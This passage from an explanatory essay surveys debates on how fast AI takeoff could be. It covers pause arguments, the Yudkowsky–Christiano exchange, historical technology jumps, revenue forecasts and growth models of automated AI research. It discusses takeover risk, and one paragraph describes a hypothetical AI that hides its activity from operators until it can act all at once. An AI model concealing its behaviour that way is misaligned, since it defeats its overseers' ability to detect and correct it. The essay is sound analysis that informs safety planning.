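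Computing power has grown enormously, but most of it is probably in use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Altman as saying that OpenAI built models it could not release because it lacked the data centres to run them. Few idle chips may therefore be available for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But far more chips are in use than in 2023, and companies could reassign them to AI research.

In 2023, Hassabis objected that only the people who signed the pause letter would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored the rest. By late 2026 coordination had become easier in one way, since the heads of several leading companies were asking for common limits and Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company to check that it keeps its promises. But Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, probably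 because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Coordination has also become harder because the companies have much more to lose. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

AI has advanced quickly since 2023, but Altman, who made the argument, now expects a faster takeoff than he did originally. He is therefore less confident of the benefit that was supposed to justify hurrying. This doesn't prove that hurrying failed to slow takeoff, which might have been even faster if AI had come later.

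### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei now wants to slow down, but he still thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

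If he is right, time close to takeoff is worth much more than time long before it, as Altman's argument requires. If a month in 2026 is worth ten in 2023, giving up 12 early months to gain 2 later ones would have been worthwhile. The low value of early months means that hurrying gave up little, but it doesn't show that hurrying gained any later months.

The comparison with bacteria also leaves out people who were not studying models, such as legislators. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law. A year's delay in 2023 would have given legislators another year before the dangerous period, though they might have spent it waiting for clearer evidence. On alignment research, Amodei disagrees with Soares and with the researchers Alexander spoke to, who thought there was plenty to learn from the models they had. He has a reason to prefer his answer, since Anthropic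 spent those years building more powerful models.

If time during takeoff is the most valuable, the case for hurrying becomes a case for slowing down once takeoff begins. OpenAI's 2023 essay said that developers would probably need to slow down together at "critical junctures", but didn't say how to recognise one. Altman announced in June 2025 that takeoff had started, although by then he was counting it from a point earlier than AGI. Fifteen months later, Amodei called for slower progress.

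## Arguments from history and theory for gradual or abrupt progress

Developing AI sooner can make takeoff slower only if the technology allows a slow takeoff. Researchers have argued about whether it does since at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or even hours, one project's AI would become far smarter than anything else in the world and could make decades' worth of inventions. Hanson expected many systems to improve side by side.

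Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's version as probably less relevant now, because Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He was a gradualist only by the standards of this debate, since *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his essay, notes that his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

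### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can design nuclear power stations. Evolution had time to add only a modest number of genes, so Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes make a mind vastly more general, and that AI developers could find one by accident.

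Christiano answers that evolution did not select for engineering ability. An ape with a slight talent for physics would have had no more offspring than its neighbours, so selection did nothing to develop that talent early. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful. If general intelligence is useful, they should find weak versions of it first and improve them gradually.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's answer explains why the human case might not repeat itself, but gives no reason to expect smooth progress. He is right that humans still prove such designs exist, but this doesn't show how likely developers are to take a sudden path. Christiano's answer also relies on developers optimising for the right things. If they train models on tests that leave out some important ability, such as learning a job over several months, that ability could lag for years and then improve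 abruptly once someone works out how to train it.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano mainly argues that before any extremely powerful AI exists, a slightly worse version will usually exist and already be worth a great deal. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Competition for those profits should therefore leave little room for an abrupt jump in capabilities.

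He reasons about self-improvement in the same way, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. At some point AI will double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He argues that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have set off the explosion.

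Yudkowsky thinks this overlooks thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows if it leads to 1.001. If two such reactions each start with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the weaker one will probably have none left and the stronger one will have about 22 million, although their multiplication rates differ by only 0.2 percent. Similarly, an AI just below the point where its improvements lead to enough further improvements to sustain the process might look like an ordinary research tool, while one just above it might soon become much more capable.

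Christiano replied that people and AI should be counted together. Human researchers already keep AI improving, and AI adds to that progress before it can sustain it alone. This reply is good as long as AI's contribution grows steadily. It is weaker if AI can help with almost every part of research but people must still do one part, because that bottleneck could hold back the whole process and then disappear. Christiano expected people to be slowing the process only modestly by the time they left it.

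### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then argued online for several hours. MIRI published the exchange that November.

Yudkowsky asked for examples of the profitable precursors. He could think of no company with 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, he said, but none was simply a slower version of it. He also cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break with the earlier trend.

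Christiano said that a large laboratory can leap ahead when it enters a field led by individual programmers, as happened with AlphaGo, because few people have looked for the easy improvements. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, which would leave no neglected field to leap ahead in. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

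A reader of the debate later objected that this depends on how the field is defined. AI as a whole may be crowded while only ten people know the technique that matters. Christiano replied that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest heavily before it overtakes the old one. Solar power and deep learning followed this pattern. Outsiders may still see a jump if a private project catches up in secret.

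Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the economy. Christiano expected AI to change it visibly before the transition to advanced AI was complete, because his test for slow takeoff requires economic output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. He said scientists can design a vaccine in a day but regulators take years to approve it, so slightly better AI would earn little until some AI became powerful enough to get around the rules.

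He also doubted that dangerous AI would give useful warnings. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would notice the rest, but one that could hide everything might act at once. An AI's behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved gradually. Christiano's argument about profitable precursors doesn't address this, because it is about what systems can do, not what they choose to reveal.

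The two struggled to find anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's theory was consistent with almost any course of events until close to the end. This is a common difficulty. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from Lex Fridman's podcast interviews and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI. The opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. New facts therefore settle little unless each side has said beforehand which facts would count against it.

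Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question that autumn on which their forecasts differed, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more and Christiano at about 8 percent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Because Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability, it should roughly double the odds in favour of the views behind his forecast relative to those behind Christiano's. But the question was how soon AI would get that good at mathematics, and it could have got there gradually or abruptly.

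### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, the research group that looked for historical cases of overhang, has also looked for sudden jumps in technology more generally. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, mostly published by 2020, covers nearly 40 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts.

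For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new record represented. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and an invention then added 50 metres at once, the jump would equal about 50 years of progress. They found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years on at least one interesting measure, and 53 others that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

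The largest of the ten jumps was the atomic bomb. It increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both cite this case, since the bomb changed warfare in a single month but may not have been an unusual advance in energy per dollar.

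Others among the ten depended more on willingness to spend than on discovery. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, had a span nearly twice as long as the previous world record because New York wanted a bridge that long. An AI company could produce a similar jump by moving most of its chips to a single training run.

These numbers don't give the odds of a jump in AI. The researchers found many of their trends by asking people to suggest technologies that might have jumped, so jumps are probably much more common in the sample than in technology as a whole. A single technology also has dozens of possible measures, and anyone who tries enough of them will find a jump in one. Old records are sparse too, and a gap of 80 years between two measurements can make steady progress look sudden or hide a real jump. The study does show that very large jumps happen, including in technologies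 as important as weapons. It gives some reason to expect smooth progress by default, but not enough to justify planning only for that.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Large language models have improved smoothly on broad measures, while some of their individual skills have appeared suddenly. As developers use more computing power and data, a model's average error in predicting the next word falls along a regular curve. In 2020 OpenAI tested versions of GPT-3 on three-digit addition. A version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved less than 10 percent of the problems, while the version with 175 billion solved 80 percent.

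Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in ability come from how the tests are scored. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives a model no credit for getting two out of three digits right. When they gave partial credit, the improvement became much smoother. Forecasters can therefore track partial scores to see a skill coming. This is less reassuring for safety, because many dangerous tasks, such as a cyberattack with 20 necessary steps, also succeed only if every step does.

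Broad measures of AI progress can also speed up without jumping. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that this length had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would grow about 6.5-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the historical rate. He found no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

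In 2026 progress became more uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports much faster progress in some areas, especially on big software tasks whose results a computer can easily check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 models will manage such tasks even when they would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas. It also raises an earlier estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to a little under 30.

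This record fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. People on Yudkowsky's side reasonably reply that they expected sudden progress only once AI could do AI research by itself. Some were mildly surprised by how smooth progress has been, but their view never depended much on the years before that point. The smooth curves are therefore weaker evidence about the takeoff itself than about the period leading up to it.

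### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both sides pay too much attention to what happens in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that each stage moves at its own speed, and that a breakthrough in methods doesn't speed up adoption very much.

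Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which turned out to miss two thirds of cases and overwhelm doctors with false alarms. Developers of self-driving cars had to spend years collecting experience on real roads, because they could not make the cars safe without it. Laws, liability and professional habits slow adoption further, often for good reasons.

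They answered critics in a follow-up guide that September, writing that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable and that having many users is not the same as deep use. Hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT by then, but according to Altman, fewer than 1 percent of its free users had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day before OpenAI made them easier to reach.

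Physical testing is the part of this position that extra intelligence has most trouble getting around. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who tests one idea at a time. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are any good, the chance of a useful pick is

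β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a perfect one has a β of 1. The perfect researcher is nearly ten times as fast when good ideas are very rare, but no faster when every idea is good. A higher β also doesn't shorten the tests themselves. In the simulations, even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, where each test lasted 100 units, but only 9.4 in a digital field, where each test lasted one.

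Some of this result is built into the model's assumptions. The tenfold limit follows from the choice of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. The model leaves out the possibility that a cleverer researcher might invent quicker tests or run a thousand of them at once. Luuk also accepts that the protection is much weaker in purely digital fields.

AI research faces few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in other fields. It needs no patients, road trials or regulatory approval, and hardly any adoption by the public. The companies that build the models are also the first to use them, on their own computers, and can often score experiments automatically. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described America's leading laboratories as already automating large parts of their research and engineering in 2026. It expected their effective workforces to grow from thousands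 to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of the workers. Hospitals could still be debating the use of an AI tool for sepsis by then.

The normal-technology view could still be right, despite this reply, if automated AI research stalls before it produces an AI that is good at everything. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The finding shows that AI is getting better at AI research, but it is not evidence about whether the resulting AI researcher could quickly match the best experts in fields where the necessary data comes from outside the laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for more than a year that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. He nonetheless explains in *Responding to objections to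 recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) why he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Slow adoption is also poor protection against a hostile AI, which could act before hospitals and law firms had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence alone gives an AI little power, and that people can limit what it has access to. Limiting access is a sensible policy aim, but predicting that it will happen depends on companies keeping tight control of agents that they have strong reasons to let work freely on the companies' own code.

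### Predictions and events by 2026

| | Revenue before the most powerful AI | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Could be small or large; world growth stays on trend | Possible, but AI may hide its abilities and people may not react |
| Christiano | Climbs to tens of trillions of dollars a year | Weaker systems cause similar but milder trouble first |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Depends on slow changes in how organisations work | Gradual adoption gives people time to see problems and respond |

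Christiano gave the most testable forecast. In 2023 he guessed that general deep-learning systems would bring in about $1 billion that year and were on course for $10 billion a year within two or three years, if not sooner. He expected annual revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth became explosive. He suggested that someone who expected a fast takeoff might put revenue at that point anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, a range of six tenfold steps. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin during each step, reaching $100 billion rules out four of the six, and the odds should shift threefold towards a slow takeoff.

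By Todd's count in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, ten times what Christiano had thought likely by about then. Christiano also underestimated revenue from programming tools. In 2021 he guessed that OpenAI's Codex might start at under $10 million a year and double annually, which gives at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its coding tool had passed a rate of $1 billion a year.

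A critic rejected the threefold shift because, he said, the theory that AGI will arrive suddenly doesn't predict how much lesser software will earn, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Christiano answered that if lesser software transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think lesser software won't do that. The critic is right about the first $100 billion, since plenty of people could have expected useful software to earn that much. Revenue in the trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff.

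The world economy is growing at about 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky expected it to stay on trend, and so far it has. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same, although sales that grow a hundredfold in about three years are hard to call normal. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects hasn't begun, but it could still come before the first one-year doubling.

Christiano was right that weaker systems would misbehave first, as the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would mostly carry on after such warnings, as he thought they had with Covid. The calls for limits and Anthropic's training delay are a somewhat better response than he predicted, but the race to build advanced AI continues.

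The remaining disagreement is narrower than it was in 2021. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, even though he doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent. They agree that the gap is not huge and that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

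### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now thinks that very rapid progress may be close. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and called the risk severe even over the next 6 to 12 months. He sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

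Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his view because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had published its finding about faster progress at Anthropic. His main short-term worry is that AI is taking over AI research, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the work. He saw "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

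On Christiano's gradual view, progress can end abruptly without a jump at any point. In 2021 he gave the example of doubling times that shrink from 12 months to 6 and then 3. Those three doublings take 21 months, and if the pattern continued, all later doublings would fit into the next three months. Weaker systems did come first and make money, as he predicted. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

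Christiano's economic forecast is harder to defend. In 2021 he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. If AI took over by November 2027, that forecast would almost certainly be wrong. AI revenue would also fall far short of the tens of trillions of dollars he expected. Even if revenue grew another hundredfold as quickly as it did the last time, it would not reach $10 trillion until about 2029 or 2030. Patel asked in the interview why revenue growth was slowing.

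Around the time of the exchange with Yudkowsky, he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic test, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined. He also told Yudkowsky that if drastic change came as early as 2025, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed and he wouldn't trust it much. His one in three chance of superintelligence within a year means he thinks it will probably take longer, in which case the economy might still change first.

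He therefore still holds his theory of how AI improves, but he is much less confident that the world will have years of obvious transformation in which to prepare. He now wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he estimates fixing security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12, which is as long as the period he is worried about.

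## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up its own development

Christiano assumed that his doublings would shorten from 12 months to 6 and then 3. Researchers who want to derive the pattern usually borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Applied to AI, the model implies that each improvement speeds up the next one by adding to the research workforce, but also slows it down by using up one of the easier ideas.

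### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of S = c × L^a × S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a reflects crowding. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time S doubles.

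While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. Since L is now proportional to S, the formula becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(a − b)

Growth speeds up as S rises if a is greater than b, and slows down if a is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research effort, so growth speeds up when r is above 1.

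Take b = 0.5. With r = 1.4, a is 0.7, so each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With r = 0.8, a is 0.4, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the differences soon add up:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 6.4 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
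| Tenth doubling | 11.2 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

AI keeps improving even when r is below 1, although people often say that the feedback loop "fizzles out" in that case. With r = 0.8, AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient in seven years without any new chips.

Researchers can estimate r from a period when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if the workforce doubled once a year and efficiency doubled 1.4 times a year, r was 1.4.

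### Why the doublings can't shrink for ever

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, and AI would then be infinitely efficient. That can't happen, because any task must require some minimum amount of computation. As software approaches this limit, r has to fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

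*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes another obstacle, which might matter sooner. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it can never fall below one month, at most 12 generations fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth could reach infinity only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough.

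If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, its ability can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow extremely fast. If an AI's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, the next four levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. At six months a generation, this takes two years. Ord thinks people should expect an explosive feedback loop to produce this kind of growth, which outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite. The difference between this and a true mathematical singularity hardly matters for safety planning.

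### Davidson's model and Forethought's estimates

Davidson's 2023 model is now mostly of historical interest, but many later models build on it. In his model, AI's abilities depend on the effective computing power used to train it, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Takeoff is the time effective computing power takes to grow from the amount needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the amount needed to train AI that can do all of them. If the second amount were 10,000 times the first and effective computing power grew twentyfold a year, takeoff would last about three years.

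Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was also about three years. He thought there was about a 25 percent chance that it would take less than a year and about a 10 percent chance that it would take less than three months, though he trusted the last figure least. His model included growing investment and better chips as well as better software, so it did not isolate what AI could achieve by improving software alone.

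*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the moment when AI can do all AI research and holds computing power fixed. Its estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden took 1.2 as their central value for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on data from computer vision.

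They thought it about 60 percent likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that more than ten years would. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which owed a lot to growing computing power, so better software would also have to make up for the lack of additional chips.

The limit on software is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson asked various people to guess how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, and had others review the guesses. He later agreed, in a comment on the work, that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A higher limit matters only if r stays above 1 long enough for software to reach it.

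### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. The paper uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compares its growth with the growth of software efficiency in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 percent ranges are wide. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the range for computer vision starts at 0.73 and the range for reinforcement learning at 0.38.

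Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which nearly all language models use and which owe much to work on computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Estimates for the same field therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how researchers measure effort.

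In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average the estimates based on papers across the three fields. Their co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. The averages are a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

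This calculation assumes that r stays constant and nothing else holds research back. The value of a is also odd, because crowding should keep it at 1 or below, whereas 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. This matters because r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between a and b determines how quickly. If r stays the same, the tenfold pace takes about 23 months with a = 1, and about 31 months with b = 0.5, as in the table above.

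In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts at today's pace, as if handing all the research to AI made no immediate difference. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If an AI uses 500,000 tokens to do what a researcher does in a day, that is equivalent to a workforce of 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an expert AI would cost about as much to run as current models.

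Applying Jones's formula to such a workforce takes it far beyond the conditions in which economists have mainly tested it, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. If a is 0.7 and the workforce grows 10,000-fold, the formula implies that progress becomes about 630 times as fast. A year's progress would then take 14 hours, yet a single large training run can take three months. The formula also contains no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

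### More researchers or better ones

The formula also treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Karthik Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding copies of a weak AI may be no more useful than adding students.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency means that a chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability means that AI can do a larger share of research tasks. A lasting acceleration requires both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has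 its own version of r, and for the acceleration to last, they must both be above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff, which gives returns of 1.07. These are continuous rates, so 0.92 means growing about 2.5-fold in a year. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates how much research time goes into tasks of each length and finds that each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If 10 percent of the work still needed people, one doubling would leave 4 percent. Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of the growth in task length, because the rest came from more computing power. The capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

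All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, only efficiency had returns of 1 or less. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

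Tadepalli counts any lasting acceleration as an explosion, but with returns (r) of 1.07 the acceleration would be very gradual. Under the simple formula, with no crowding and a first doubling of nine months (which matches the growth rate of 0.92), progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast. AI would have to become about a quadrillion times as efficient in that time, and software would probably reach its limits first. With an r of about 1.4, Chan and colleagues get the same speed-up in a year and a half. For planning, how far r is above 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above 1.

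### Experiments that need more computing power

The simple formula ignores a limit on research, which is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as to run. If good thinking can replace experiments, a larger workforce can keep making progress with the same hardware. But if every new idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will have to wait for the same machines.

Economists use a number, ρ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other. If labour and computing are equally important to start with, even unlimited labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|). In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if ρ = −0.2, and about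 6 times as fast if ρ = −0.4.

A limit of this kind would keep progress from accelerating forever, but it may still be too high to keep people safe. What now takes a year would take two months at 6 times the present pace and 12 days at 30 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace the computing used for experiments. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution. Labour can largely replace computing if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of computing eventually stops the acceleration if it is below 1.

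Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power was 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. But full-scale tests use more computing power as models grow, so they made a second estimate based on the number of nearly full-scale experiments a company could afford. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero. On that estimate, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI's help.

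Neither result deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, but the second estimate depends on variation in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

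Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which labour can partly replace computing. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, extra labour has only a third of its full effect, so their estimates of r are divided by three. In that case, even the estimate for language models falls from about 1.9 to about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion from software alone.

The main reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-scale test would use. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But some improvements appear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and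 much smaller gains when it uses little. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on computing is mixed, and limited computing power is the friction most likely to prevent an explosion altogether.

### Tasks that resist automation

People may have to keep doing some parts of research, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. The damage this does depends on how large those parts are and whether progress elsewhere can make up for them. In Tadepalli's model, if AI does a share s of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research can go at most

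(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone. Here σ measures how far tasks can replace one another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

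The largest figures in the table are ceilings that no company would get near, because it would run out of chips first. But the last few tasks matter, because automating 99 percent of the work instead of 90 percent raises the ceiling tenfold when σ = 0.

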